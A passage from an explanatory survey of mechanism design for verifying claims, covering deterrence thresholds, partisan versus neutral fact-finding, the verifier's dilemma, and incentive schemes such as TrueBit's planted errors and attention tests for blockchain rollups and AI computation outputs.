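| Claimant's ally | 0.4 | never checks |
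| Claimant's opponent | never checks | 0.2 |

An opponent has no reason to check if the judge is going to reject the proposal anyway, nor does an ally if the judge is going to approve it. When these partisans do check, they accept twice the cost that the judge's own fact-checker would. For example, an approval is worth 1 to the ally, while approving a good proposal is worth only 0.5 to the judge. Levkun points out that this ranking depends on how much each side has at stake, so a fact-checker that cared more about the judge's welfare would check more.

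More checking improves the judge's decisions, but it does not usually stop the lying. A claimant with a bad proposal loses nothing by calling it good, because the worst outcome is rejection, which it would also get by telling the truth. Levkun finds that false claims disappear only if checks never fail and the fact-checker always checks the claim made by claimants with good proposals. Even then, claimants with bad proposals are indifferent between lying and saying nothing, and the model assumes that they follow the equilibrium the fact-checker prefers.

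The verifier prefers claimants with false claims to stay silent, because it then has only true claims to check. If the judge would reject a claim without a check, a verifier on the judge's side will pay up to 0.5 for a check that never fails, but no more than 0.25 for one with even a tiny chance of failure. When checks are perfect, the claimant's ally will pay the most to deter lies if the judge leans towards rejection, and the claimant's opponent will pay the most if the judge leans towards approval. Only a verifier on the judge's side has a reason to check in both situations.

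When the judge leans towards approval, claimants can also avoid being checked by saying nothing. This works if the judge approves silent claimants, and no amount of fact-checking can help. The judge can prevent this by treating silence as evidence against the claimant.

The fact-checker's commitment to its policy matters because checking looks like a waste of money once it has deterred every lie, just as an audit by the judge does. Levkun suggests that a fact-checker might keep to its policy to protect its reputation with future claimants and judges.

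A judge who investigates in person may instead be tempted to investigate too much. *Essays on Strategic Communication* (Habu, 2023) studies this problem. Checking whether a source is trustworthy protects the judge from bad information, but it can make the source less willing to provide information. The judge's best plan involves deliberately not learning some things, which is hard to stick to. Habu shows that the judge can get the same result as this plan by delegating the investigation to a third party that is partly hostile to the source and partly on the judge's side.

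### Why hire partisans to search

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes a case for partisan investigators that applies even when the judge can choose and pay them. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out the model. The judge can choose *A*, *B* or the status quo, and there may be evidence for *A*, for *B*, for both or for neither. If both sides have evidence, the two pieces cancel out and the judge keeps the status quo, as if nobody had found anything. A contract cannot refer to the evidence itself, so the judge pays investigators according to the decision, as a client might pay a lawyer only for winning.

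Suppose each search costs *K* and has a 1/4 chance of finding evidence. A neutral investigator who is rewarded whenever the judge chooses *A* or *B* has a 1/4 chance of the reward if they search on only one side. Searching on both sides raises this to only 3/8, because evidence for one side may cancel out evidence for the other. The reward must therefore be 8*K* to make the second search worthwhile, and the judge pays 3*K* on average for work that costs 2*K*. If each search had at least a 1/2 chance of finding evidence, no reward would make the second search worthwhile.

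This problem does not arise with two advocates who each earn a reward only if their own side wins. Each has a 3/16 chance of finding evidence when the other finds none, so a reward of 16*K*/3 exactly covers the cost of searching on average. The judge therefore pays an average of 2*K* for both searches. According to *Partisan Advocates*, an article that extends this model, hiring people who already favour one side is even cheaper.

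Beniers and colleagues add that the order of the searches matters. If both advocates search at once and one succeeds early, the other can at best restore the status quo, and will give up unless the judge rewards that outcome too. But if the judge does, an advocate can sometimes collect the reward without doing any work. If the advocates search in turn, as a claimant and a verifier do, the judge can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first found. This lowers the total cost, though the decision takes longer or rests on less evidence.

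Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds that partisans have an advantage that does not depend on how much effort searching takes. Even if a neutral arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, the arbitrator makes better decisions by hearing them than by relying on its own information. This is because the arbitrator can choose which party has to prove its case, and can learn something if that party fails.

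### Evidence that helps the other side

An opposed verifier wants to refute the claimant's lies but doesn't want to confirm its true statements. For example, a recipient who wants a refund will hide the parcel that would prove the courier honest. Beniers and colleagues assume that agents cannot conceal what they find, and Lipman's version of the general rule assumes that if one speaker hides something, another can show it. Without such assumptions, conflicting interests may not be enough. In the building project, for example, only the firm could refute its own claim that a medium threat was low.

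*Costly Evidence and Systems of Fact-Finding* (Bull, 2009) compares partisan and neutral fact-finding when litigants can suppress evidence that damages their case. Suppressing evidence and requesting it from the other side both cost money, and Bull counts both costs against a legal system.

The evidence partisans do show is also unrepresentative. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models a court that sees only the most favourable evidence from each side and bases its decision on the difference between the two. A neutral investigator instead averages all the evidence collected. The parties know more about the case than the investigator does, and neither system is always better.

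A partisan verifier may also attack true claims. Fluet and Lanzi (2021) find that cross-examination by the opposing side does not always improve decisions, because it can make a truthful witness look like a liar as well as expose a real one. If honest claimants are nearly as likely as liars to be discredited, checking does little to deter lying.

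## How likely and how costly must exposure be to deter a lie?

Suppose for now that verifiers expose each lie with a fixed probability *p*, leaving aside why anyone would bother to check a claim.

### The deterrence threshold

Relative to telling the truth, a claimant gains *G* if its lie goes undetected and loses *F* if the lie is exposed. If the probability of exposure is *p*, lying is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* on average. This is positive when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *F*) and negative when *p* is above it, so *G*/(*G* + *F*) is the deterrence threshold.

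Suppose a courier can gain a £4 fee by falsely reporting a delivery. If someone exposes the lie, the courier loses the fee and pays a fine:

| Fine | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| £1 | 80% |
| £4 | 50% |
| £36 | 10% |
| £396 | 1% |

A large fine can make up for a low chance of exposure, but only if the courier can pay it. *Limited liability* is a cap on what an agent can lose. Suppose the courier keeps a £400 phone and reports it as delivered. If someone exposes the lie, the courier has to return the phone and loses a £100 deposit, which is the most the platform can take. The threshold chance of exposure is then 400/500, or 80%. If only one doorstep in five has a camera, the chance of exposure is at most 20%, and the platform would need a penalty of £1,600 to deter the theft.

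The courier may also have sold the phone and spent the money by the time the lie comes out. Lying is then worth *G* − *pF*, because the courier keeps the gain even if caught, and the threshold rises to *G*/*F*. A fine smaller than the gain deters nobody, even if exposure is certain. Ferraioli and Ventre (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, study this case, in which the judge checks claims only after acting on them. If the fine is 100 times the largest possible gain, the judge needs to check each agent with a probability of only 1/100. Ferraioli and Ventre doubt that a judge could enforce such fines.

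Heavy fines on some agents also can't make up for being unable to check others. Ferraioli and Ventre show, for example, that a judge who wants to build a bridge only if enough people value it highly may have to be able to check almost everyone. Their standard is strict, though, because telling the truth must look best even to an agent that compares the worst possible result of honesty with the best possible result of lying.

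### Partial and probabilistic verification

Some lies are riskier than others. In the *partial verification* model, which Green and Laffont introduced in 1986, each false claim is either impossible to make or completely safe, depending on the true state. *Mechanism Design* (Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which a judge may do better by letting some agents lie. It has three types of agent, which could be novice, competent and expert carpenters. Each can pass for one grade above their own, but not two. An employer wants to hire the competent carpenters and the experts, and everyone wants the job.

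If the employer hires everyone who claims to be at least competent, novices will claim it too. The employer could pay novices to admit they are novices, but this would cost as much as the job is worth to them. Instead, it can hire only those who claim to be experts. Competent carpenters will then lie and get the job, but novices can't do the same, so the employer hires the people it wanted and pays nothing extra. However, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest arrangement of this kind is computationally hard even in quite simple cases.

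Ruling out large lies may achieve nothing if agents can still tell small ones. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, when at least three candidates could win an election, the only voting rule under which no voter ever gains by misreporting their preferences is to let one voter decide. Caragiannis and colleagues show that this remains true even if the only lie a voter can tell is to swap two neighbouring candidates in their ranking. A large lie is equivalent to a series of small ones, and a rule that makes every small lie unprofitable makes the large ones unprofitable too. Partial verification helps more when it works in one direction, for example when a machine can understate its speed but not overstate it.

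Caragiannis and colleagues then let each lie have any probability of being caught, which they call *probabilistic verification*. Suppose a machine claims to need 60 minutes for a job but really needs 50. The judge can look at it only once, at a random moment between the 40th and the 80th minute. If the judge looks between the 50th and the 60th minute, the machine has already stopped and the lie is caught. This happens with probability 1/4. A bigger lie is more likely to be caught, up to a maximum probability of 1/2.

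If every lie carries some risk of exposure, a judge that can make large enough payments can carry out any plan. It doesn't need fines, because it can promise every agent a bonus and withhold it from those it catches lying. If the courier that sold the phone had a 20% chance of exposure, a bonus of £400/0.2, or £2,000, would deter the theft. Deterrence is therefore still possible under limited liability, but the judge bears the cost, because it has to pay the bonus to every honest courier. No bonus can deter a lie that carries no risk of exposure, since the liar will collect the bonus too.

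### Overpaying some agents to save on checks

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) look for the best use of a limited number of checks. In their model, students mark their own home exams and report a score between 0 and 1. They all want the highest possible grade, and the teacher can make some of them retake the exam under supervision. The teacher must give honest students at least their true score and cannot give anyone a grade below −*L*.

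The best rule has a cutoff, *c*. Students who report *c* or less all get the grade *c*, and the teacher doesn't check them. The teacher checks anyone who reports a higher score *t* with probability (*t* − *c*)/(*t* + *L*), and gives them a grade of −*L* if the report is false. This probability is the deterrence threshold again. A student can always get *c* without being checked, so falsely reporting *t* gains at most *t* − *c* if undetected and loses at least *c* + *L* if exposed.

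Under limited liability, where the lowest possible grade is 0, a teacher who sets a cutoff of 0.6 checks one in three of the students who report 0.9. If some students deserve 0 and the teacher wants every grade to be exact, the cutoff must be 0, and the teacher must check everyone who claims more than that. With a higher cutoff, the weakest students get better grades than they deserve. Meir and colleagues use the real distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, to calculate that checking 20% of students would keep the average excess below 5% of the grade.

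These figures are for checks that never err. But an honest student who expects to score 0.6 may get 0.5 when checked, so a teacher who punished every mismatch would punish honest students. Meir and colleagues suggest checking each student with a probability equal to the score they report, *x*. A student who is not checked gets a grade of *x* + 0.25. One who is checked retakes the exam and gets twice the new score minus 0.75. If the student's true average is *t*, the expected grade is 0.25 + 2*xt* − *x*², which is highest when *x* equals *t*. A student with an average of 0.6 can expect 0.61 by reporting it honestly and 0.57 by claiming 0.8.

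Under this rule the teacher never has to decide whether anyone lied. But if true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half the students have to retake the exam, and some will get negative grades. Meir and colleagues conjecture that under limited liability, no rule for unreliable checks can beat a mix of checking everyone and giving everyone full marks.

### When the judge decides whether to check

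In these models the judge fixes the probability of a check in advance. In *Lie Detection* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2022), the judge instead decides whether to check after hearing the claim. A suspect can give a precise account, with details that the judge can check, or a vague one. Innocent suspects always give a precise account, so the judge convicts anyone who is vague. Guilty suspects can invent a precise account, but the mental effort lowers their payoff by *λ*. A check gives the right answer with probability *r*. If it shows that the account is false, the suspect gets a penalty *π* on top of the conviction.

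Let acquittal be worth 1 to the suspect and conviction 0. If the judge checked every precise account, inventing one would be worth (1 − *r*) − *rπ* − *λ* to a guilty suspect, where *r* is the reliability of the checks, *π* is the extra penalty for being caught lying, and *λ* is the effort of inventing the account. Deterrence requires this value to be negative. The judge doesn't have to check every account, but if a guilty suspect would gain by lying even when every account was checked, checking less often could not deter the lie. With *r* = 0.8 and *λ* = 0.1, *π* must be more than 0.125.

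When this condition is met, guilty suspects lie sometimes rather than always. A heavier penalty then doesn't change how often they lie, because the judge responds by checking less, as in the game between the software vendor and its customer. More reliable checks do reduce lying. Suppose half of all suspects are guilty, the judge minds both kinds of wrong verdict equally, and a check costs a tenth of what a correct verdict is worth. Guilty suspects then lie 43% of the time if checks are 80% reliable, and 25% if they are 90% reliable.

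### When better detection leads to more lying

Ederer and Min (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, find that better detection can increase lying. Suppose a claimant always wants the judge to accept its proposal. One proposal in three is good, and the judge accepts any proposal that is at least as likely to be good as bad. Before the claimant learns whether its proposal is good, it commits to how often it will lie in each case, as a company might by fixing its reporting procedures, and the judge knows this policy.

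Without any lie detection, the claimant's best policy is to call all the good proposals good, along with half of the bad ones. Out of six proposals, it will then describe two good ones and two bad ones as good. The odds are even, which is just enough for the judge to accept all four. If the judge can now detect some of the lies, the claims that pass become more credible, and the claimant can lie about more of the bad proposals until the odds are even again. Ederer and Min's formulas give these results:

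| Chance of detecting a lie | Bad proposals called good | Good proposals called bad | Proposals accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 25% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 80% | 94% | 63% | 50% | 83% |

The judge could make 67% of its decisions correctly by rejecting every proposal, so detecting lies doesn't help it until the detection rate passes 50%. Beyond that point, the claimant is already lying about every bad proposal and starts to lie about good ones too, because a judge who catches it falsely calling a proposal "bad" knows that the proposal is good.

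With more than two possible states, lie detection may be worthless however reliable it is. Suppose proposals can be bad, acceptable or excellent, and the judge would knowingly accept all but the bad ones. The claimant can commit to calling acceptable proposals excellent, excellent proposals acceptable, and some bad proposals acceptable and others excellent. Both labels are then always false, so a judge who detects a lie learns nothing new. A refutation is useful only if the judge learns something from it about the true state.

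### When a small chance of detection is enough

Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and Consequences*, reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. His model fits a department that tells a finance office how much money it needs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The office wants to grant exactly what the department needs. The department wants 10 more than it needs, and would dislike getting far more or far less than that. If the department names a false figure, the office detects the lie with probability *p* but doesn't learn the true figure.

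Suppose the office believes any claim unless it detects a lie. If it does, it grants 0 when the claim was 50 or more, and 100 when the claim was lower. A department that needs 40 but wants 50 is tempted to claim 50. In the model, its loss is the square of the difference between the budget it wants and the one it gets. If it tells the truth, it gets 10 less than it wants, for a loss of 100. An undetected lie reduces the loss to 0, and a detected one raises it to 50², or 2,500. Compared with honesty, lying saves 100 if undetected and adds 2,400 if detected, so the threshold chance of detection is 100/(100 + 2,400), or 4%. The department with the most to gain from lying needs slightly less than 40, which raises the threshold to 4.2%.

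Balbuzanov's full result sets an upper limit on detection as well as a lower one:

| How much more the department wants | Detection rates at which full honesty is possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% to 98%, or 100% |
| 20 | 20% to 87%, or 100% |
| 25 | 50% or 100% |
| More than 25 | 100% |

The upper limit exists because some departments may want the office to detect their lies. The threat of a zero budget can't deter a department that needs nothing from claiming 10, since honesty would also get it zero. The office must therefore respond to a false claim of 10 with a larger budget, but whatever amount it chooses may be just what another department wants. If the office grants 100, for example, a department that needs 90 will claim 10 when detection is almost certain. The problem disappears if detection is completely certain, because the department that needs nothing can then never get away with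 its lie.

Allowing vague claims also solves this problem. Suppose departments may name a range and the office grants the lowest figure in it. A department that needs 10 says "between 10 and 95". A department that needs 90 could truthfully say the same, but the office would grant it only 10. As long as the department wants less than 25 extra, full honesty is possible at any detection rate above the lower limit.

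Honesty is possible in this game but not guaranteed, because Balbuzanov shows that the game also has equilibria in which the department reveals much less. The honest equilibria depend on the office assuming, when it detects a lie, that the department's true need is at one end of the scale.

The two models disagree mainly because they differ in how much exposure hurts the claimant. In Ederer and Min's model, as in Levkun's, a claimant caught calling a bad proposal good is no worse off than if it had been honest, so *F* is zero and the deterrence threshold is 100%. The claimant limits its lies only to stay believable, and better detection makes it more believable. Balbuzanov's finance office can't impose fines either, but its response to a detected lie leaves most departments much worse off than honesty would have. It can respond this way because its interests partly overlap with the department's.

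The effect of detection also depends on whether the claimant can commit to a policy. Ederer and Min find that if it cannot commit at all, the judge always benefits from better detection. They cite a model by Dziuda and Salas (2018) in which the speaker and listener have no common interests but the speaker cannot commit, and better detection leads to more honesty. Even partial commitment can remove this benefit. In the example with a 25% detection rate, the judge gains nothing from detection as long as the claimant has at least a one in three chance of being bound by its policy.

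### Checking only when too many agents claim the same thing

A judge who knows how many agents of each type there are may be able to deter every lie without carrying out any checks. Meir and colleagues illustrate this with what they call a toy mechanism, in which a teacher knows that two of five students deserve 90, one deserves 70 and two deserve 50, but doesn't know which students they are. After hearing the students' reports, the teacher finds the highest score that more students claim than deserve, and everyone who claimed it has to retake the exam. If there is no such score, as when everyone tells the truth, nobody has to retake it.

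If the student who deserves 70 claims 90, and one of those who deserve 50 claims 70, three students claim 90, so all three retake the exam. The liar among them would have done better by telling the truth. But if that student goes back to claiming 70, two students claim 70 and only one deserves it, so the other liar is certain to be checked. The same reasoning works for any set of exaggerated claims. The students who deserve the highest falsely claimed score also claim it, so that score always has a surplus of claimants.

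The only Nash equilibrium is for all the students to tell the truth, and the teacher then checks nobody. The result holds under limited liability and even if retake scores vary by chance. Honest students get slightly more than they deserve, but the teacher can make this excess arbitrarily small.

The teacher has to know the numbers exactly, which Meir and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. If two students deserved 90 but the teacher thought three did, another student could falsely claim it without a check. If the teacher thought only one did, both honest top students would have to retake the exam every time. Whether honesty is a student's best choice also now depends on what the others report. If one of the top students mistakenly reported 70, the student who deserved 70 could claim 90 without a check, because the number of students claiming each grade would still match what the teacher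 expected.

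## Why would anyone check a claim they expect to be true?

The calculations so far took the probability of exposure as given. But a verifier that has to spend resources on each check decides how often to check, and it has little reason to check if it expects every claim to be true.

### The verifier's dilemma

Suppose the delivery platform pays a neighbour £20 for exposing a false delivery report, and walking over to look takes effort worth 50p to the neighbour. If the courier were always honest, a neighbour who always checked would lose 50p on every report and never earn the £20. The neighbour would do better to stay at home, but then the courier would gain by lying. Researchers call this problem the *verifier's dilemma*.

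The platform might instead pay the neighbour for every check, whatever it finds. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* that this doesn't help if verifiers can report only "passed" or "failed". When a claim is true, a verifier that checks it will report "passed", but it could send the same report without checking and collect the same payment for less work. So whatever payments the judge sets, there is no equilibrium in which claimants are certain to be honest and verifiers are certain to check.

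The name comes from research on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together without a central authority. Truebit's *Don't just trust, verify* says that a 2015 paper by the company's founder, Jason Teutsch, introduced it. On Bitcoin, and on Ethereum at the time, computers called miners raced to add the next batch of transactions and earn a reward. The rules also required them to check the batches that others added, but nobody paid them for this, and it slowed them down in the race. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame the dilemma for an incident in July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the whole Bitcoin network.

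### Claims that stand unless someone challenges them

Large calculations become very expensive if every computer on a blockchain repeats them. An *optimistic rollup* does the calculations elsewhere and posts only the results to the blockchain. Each result stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period. Delphi Digital's *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic Rollups (ARDC Research Deliverable)* gives the typical period as seven days and put the assets held in such systems at over $30 billion.

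*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to the outputs of AI models. In a dispute, the two sides compare their records of the calculation's state at its midpoint. If the records agree there, the error must be in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this 30 times narrows a calculation of a billion steps down to one, which the blockchain carries out itself. Anyone who redoes the calculation can therefore refute a false result, so a single honest verifier is enough.

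Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, ask how often a verifier driven only by money would do so. Checking a claim costs the verifier *C*. The claimant has put down a stake of *R*, which goes to the verifier if it exposes a false claim. If a false claim goes undetected, the claimant gains *U* and the verifier loses *L*. In each cell the verifier's payoff comes first:

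| | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | *R* − *C*, −*R* | −*C*, 0 |
| Verifier does not check | −*L*, *U* | 0, 0 |

As long as *C* is less than *R* + *L*, no cell is stable, for the reasons that applied to the software vendor and its customer. To find the mixed equilibrium, let *x* be the probability that the claimant lies and *y* the probability that the verifier checks. Checking earns the verifier *xR* − *C* on average, and not checking earns it −*xL*. These are equal when

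*x* = *C*/(*R* + *L*).

Honesty earns the claimant 0, and lying earns it (1 − *y*)*U* − *yR*. These are equal when

*y* = *U*/(*R* + *U*).

Mamageishvili and Felten suggest realistic values of $1 for a check, $1 million for the claimant's stake, $100,000 for the verifier's loss and $1 billion for the assets that a successful lie could steal. With these values, the claimant lies about once in 1.1 million claims, and the verifier checks 99.9% of claims. A theft succeeds only if the claimant lies and the verifier doesn't check, which happens in about 1 in 1.1 billion claims.

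Thefts would be rare, but each would cost $1 billion, so the average loss is still 91 cents per claim, nearly as much as the $1 cost of a check. The verifier earns an average of 91 cents per check and pays $1, so it loses an average of 9 cents per claim and would rather not be a verifier unless somebody also pays it a regular fee.

Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than this, because some verifiers are altruistic or care about their reputation. Teutsch and Reitwießner, however, doubt that anyone in a large public system would keep donating computing power, and they design for verifiers who want only profit.

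### Why a larger reward can mean less checking

The obvious response is to pay more for catching lies. Mamageishvili and Felten's formulas give these results for larger stakes, with the other values unchanged:

| Claimant's stake | Claims that are false | Claims the verifier checks | Undetected lies per billion claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 99.9% | 0.91 |
| $10 million | 1 in 10.1 million | 99.0% | 0.98 |
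| $100 million | 1 in 100.1 million | 90.9% | 0.91 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 50.0% | 0.50 |

A larger reward makes the claimant lie less, because if it kept lying at the old rate, the verifier would check every claim and lying would never benefit the claimant. Lies become rarer until the larger reward again only just makes checking worthwhile. The claimant also has more to lose, so fewer checks are enough to keep it from lying all the time. In the licensing game, a heavier penalty left the rate of cheating unchanged because the vendor gained nothing from the penalty. Here the verifier receives the penalty, so lying and checking both fall.

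The two effects nearly cancel out. Undetected lies are most frequent when the stake is √(*UL*), here $10 million, and they become rarer than at $1 million only when the stake exceeds $100 million.

The verifier usually can't receive the whole stake either. If it could, a claimant could delay the system for free by posting a false claim, challenging it under another name and winning back its own stake. Rollups therefore destroy part of a forfeited stake. If the verifier received only half, the claimant would lie once in 600,000 claims.

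### Why cheaper checks may not end lying

In Mamageishvili and Felten's game, halving the cost of a check halves the rate of lying. Lowering that cost reduces lying more dependably than offering a larger reward, but only if the claimant has a stake to lose.

*Cheap Talk with Costly Verification* (Shaver, 2025) studies a judge who checks claims but cannot fine anyone. In one example, a lobbyist tells a legislator that studies show a policy works. The legislator can look up the studies, at a cost the lobbyist doesn't know. Looking them up shows whether the claim is true, but not how good the policy is.

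Suppose the policy is equally likely to be worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and the legislator's support matches the value they expect the policy to have. If no lobbyist ever lied, the legislator would never look anything up, and a lobbyist with a worthless policy could claim it was worth 1. Shaver proves that some lobbyists must therefore lie in any equilibrium where their claims affect the legislator's decision.

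In one such equilibrium, the lobbyists with worthless policies all lie, half of them claiming 0.5 and half claiming 1. Two out of three claims at each level are true. The legislator's loss is the square of the error, so checking reduces the expected loss by about 0.22 for a claim of 1 and 0.06 for a claim of 0.5. If checks never cost more than 0.05, the legislator checks every claim and catches every lie. The lobbyists with worthless policies still have no reason to stop lying, because they have nothing to lose, like Levkun's claimants with bad proposals.

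Checking does deter lobbyists with the middle policy, which is worth 0.5. If one of them claimed 1 and the legislator found out that this was false, the legislator would assume the policy was worthless. This threat is weaker when checks may be expensive, and these lobbyists may then lie too if the middle policy is instead worth less than 0.5.

Shaver contrasts this with models in which the judge learns of lies at a fixed rate, whatever the judge expects. In those models, some claims can be completely reliable because the checks continue even when nobody lies. A judge who chooses when to check will not check a claim that is always true, so liars would soon start to use it.

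### Where a penalty for not checking can come from

The verifier's loss, *L*, also lowers the rate of lying, but only slightly when the reward is large. Without *L*, the claimant in Mamageishvili and Felten's example would lie once in 1 million claims instead of once in 1.1 million. They assume *L* cannot exceed the claimant's stake, so it could at most halve the rate of lying.

A penalty for missing a lie is also hard to impose, because a judge cannot fine a verifier over a lie that nobody has noticed, and a subtle lie might never be discovered. If the claimant stole everything in a rollup, the theft would be obvious, and the verifier might lose its own stake or see it become worthless.

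Mamageishvili and Felten consider outsiders who stake nothing but can challenge a claim after the official verifier has let it pass. An outsider whose challenge succeeds wins the stakes of both the claimant and the verifier. With one verifier and one outsider, however, the outsider never checks. Lies are already so rare that the combined stakes would barely cover the cost of checking even if the outsider were sure to collect them, and the verifier usually finds the lie first. The claimant could also act as the outsider and expose its own false claim to collect the verifier's stake, instead of stealing from the whole system.

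A more reliable way to penalise a verifier for not checking is to test it on some cases where the judge already knows what a diligent verifier would report.

### Errors planted on purpose

If claimants lied slightly more often than *C*/(*R* + *L*), the verifier would check every claim. No claimant would want to lie that often, since it would lose its stake each time it lied, but Mamageishvili and Felten point out that the system's designer could post the false claims instead. In their example, the designer would have to plant just over one false claim in every 1.1 million, which would cost about 91 cents per claim. But if a claim arrived every ten minutes, the verifier would have to wait about 21 years for each planted error.

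Teutsch and Reitwießner plant errors far more often in TrueBit, their system for outsourcing calculations from Ethereum. A random draw decides which answers will be wrong:

1. The agent that does the calculation, called the solver, prepares a correct answer and a wrong one. It publishes a *hash* of each, a short code that commits it to the answer without revealing it.
2. The draw then tells the solver which answer to present. In one task out of 1,000, on average, it must present the wrong one. The draw combines the solver's secret number with data that the blockchain produces only after the solver has committed itself, so neither the customer nor the verifiers can predict it.
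3. Verifiers decide whether to challenge the answer. If they challenge a planted error, they share a jackpot, and the solver reveals the correct answer to the customer.

Because an average of one task in 1,000 contains a planted error, the jackpot must be at least 1,000 times the cost of a check. TrueBit never pays out more than a third of its jackpot fund at once, so a $3 million fund could support checks that cost up to $1,000 each. Customers pay into the fund through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 5 to 50 times the cost of the calculation. For a calculation that costs $10, a customer would pay $50 to $500 for verification. The range is wide because the tax has to attract at least one verifier to every task, and verifiers may demand extra pay because their income arrives in rare, large sums.

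Large jackpots also attract fraud. If the jackpot averaged 1,000 units of currency per task and the solver's deposit were only 10, a solver could give a false answer, challenge it under another name and gain 990. Deposits must therefore be larger than the expected jackpot.

An attacker may give up a jackpot to drive verifiers away. TrueBit sharply reduces the payout when several verifiers challenge the same error, so nobody can profit by challenging it repeatedly. An attacker who finds a planted error can challenge it a hundred times, which leaves almost nothing for the honest verifiers. If they conclude checking no longer pays and leave, the attacker can post its own false answer. Teutsch and Reitwießner recommend that verifiers choose tasks at random and estimate their income from the number of active verifiers, not from recent payouts.

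### Proving that one has checked

Zhao and colleagues' proof applies only to verifiers that report "passed" or "failed". A judge can get around it by asking for something that a verifier could know only by checking.

Their own solution applies to training AI models. The trainer divides the work into stages and uses a prescribed sequence of random numbers in each, so that anyone who repeats a stage gets the same result. In some stages, the trainer uses one of two alternative sequences instead. These stages act as flags for the verifier to find. Unlike TrueBit's planted errors, the flags do no harm, because the model is still properly trained. The trainer commits to the positions of the flags in advance and reveals them after the verifier has reported.

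There are two kinds of flag because, with only one, a verifier could report a flag without further work whenever a stage didn't match the normal sequence. With two kinds, a guess is wrong half the time, and the penalty for a wrong report is larger than the reward for a right one. If one stage in ten has a flag, Zhao and colleagues' condition requires a reward of more than 21 times the cost of repeating a stage.

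Mamageishvili and Felten propose random proofs of checking for rollups. A formula combines the correct result with a secret number that belongs to the verifier, and the outcome tells the verifier whether it has to post a response. Only a verifier that has worked out the result can tell when its turn has come, and the claimant publishes the result only after the deadline. Let *P* be the probability that the verifier has to respond, *p* its payment for doing so and *c* the cost of posting. If it doesn't respond when it should, it loses *L*. Checking pays if

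*P* > *C*/(*p* − *c* + *L*).

Suppose a check costs $1, a response earns $1,000 after costs, and a missed response costs $1,000. A verifier that has already signed up will check every claim if it has to respond more than once in 2,000 claims. But at that rate it earns only about 50 cents per claim, which is less than the cost of a check, so it would not sign up. To cover the cost of checking, it must earn a response payment at least once in 1,000 claims, and slightly more often to make up for the interest it loses on its stake. The proofs ensure that the verifier checks, but Mamageishvili and Felten conclude that the designer still pays at least the full cost of every check.

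*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) requires several solvers to each submit a result and prove that they calculated it independently, instead of using jackpots and planted errors. Solvers therefore cannot stay silent the way a lazy verifier can.

### Random attention tests

A judge can also rely on fines alone. In Conway and colleagues' version for AI outputs, a verifier that misses a required response pays a fine. They prove that if the probability of having to respond, multiplied by the fine, is greater than the cost of checking, then in the only equilibrium the verifier always checks and the claimant never lies. This holds however rare lies are, because checking is worthwhile for the verifier even when it finds no lie.

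In one example, an AI output costs $0.001 to compute, the response probability is 0.1%, and the fine is $1. The expected fine equals the cost of computing the output, so the verifier is indifferent between checking and not checking. Either the probability or the fine would have to be slightly higher to make checking worthwhile. The test would add about $0.002 to the cost of each request, most of it split equally between blockchain fees and interest on the money set aside for the fine.

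In *Looking for Attention*, Lee (2025) works out a similar test for rollups in more detail. The claimant posts its result only as a hash that summarises the state of all the accounts. The blockchain then sometimes picks one verifier at random and gives it a limited time to supply the two codes from which the hash was computed. The verifier can do this only if it has processed the transactions. The blockchain can check the response with one short calculation.

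As in Conway and colleagues' test, the expected fine has to cover the cost of staying alert. Lee assumes that a verifier spends $600 a month on computing and that a claim arrives every ten minutes, so staying alert costs about 14 cents per claim. With ten verifiers and a $498 fine, the blockchain then has to test a verifier on only 0.28% of claims, or about once every two and a half days.

Each verifier can expect a test about every 25 days. (Lee's figure of 75 days fits a cost of $200 a month, not $600.) A verifier that stopped working would save about $498 in computing costs over those 25 days, the same as the fine. With 100 verifiers, the blockchain would need to run ten times as many tests to test each one as often.

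Lee also considers a claimant that can manipulate the random draw so that no test takes place when it lies. This doesn't matter if the verifiers are already alert, since the tests on honest claims keep them working and they will catch the lie anyway.

The test does not show that a verifier could win a dispute. Lee cites a 2024 software configuration problem on a rollup called Kroma as an example of what can go wrong after a verifier has done its calculations correctly. The fines also fall on verifiers that are offline for innocent reasons. The fines don't pay for the checking, and somebody has to fund the regular fee that Lee's verifiers earn.

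### What the record of challenges can reveal

Neither Mamageishvili and Felten nor Lee reports how often verifiers challenge claims on working rollups. Their results come from models that use assumed stakes and estimated computing costs. Lee cites Kroma's April 2024 announcement of the first successful challenge on its network, but one challenge isn't enough to estimate a rate.

Even a full count would be hard to interpret. Lee points out that verifiers post almost nothing when claims are true, so an outside observer can't tell a diligent verifier from one that is only online. A year without challenges could mean that verifiers checked every claim and found no lies, or that they checked none. Lies are so rare in Mamageishvili and Felten's equilibrium that it would also produce an almost empty record.

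Planted errors and attention tests would provide better evidence, because the judge knows how many it has set and can measure what share of the errors the verifiers catch and what share of the tests they answer.

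## Do more verifiers deter more lies?

A judge that doubts whether one verifier will expose a lie can add others. This raises the chance that at least one has the evidence, and a lying claimant would have to bribe more of them. But if checking takes effort, each verifier may leave the work to the rest.

### How quickly coverage grows

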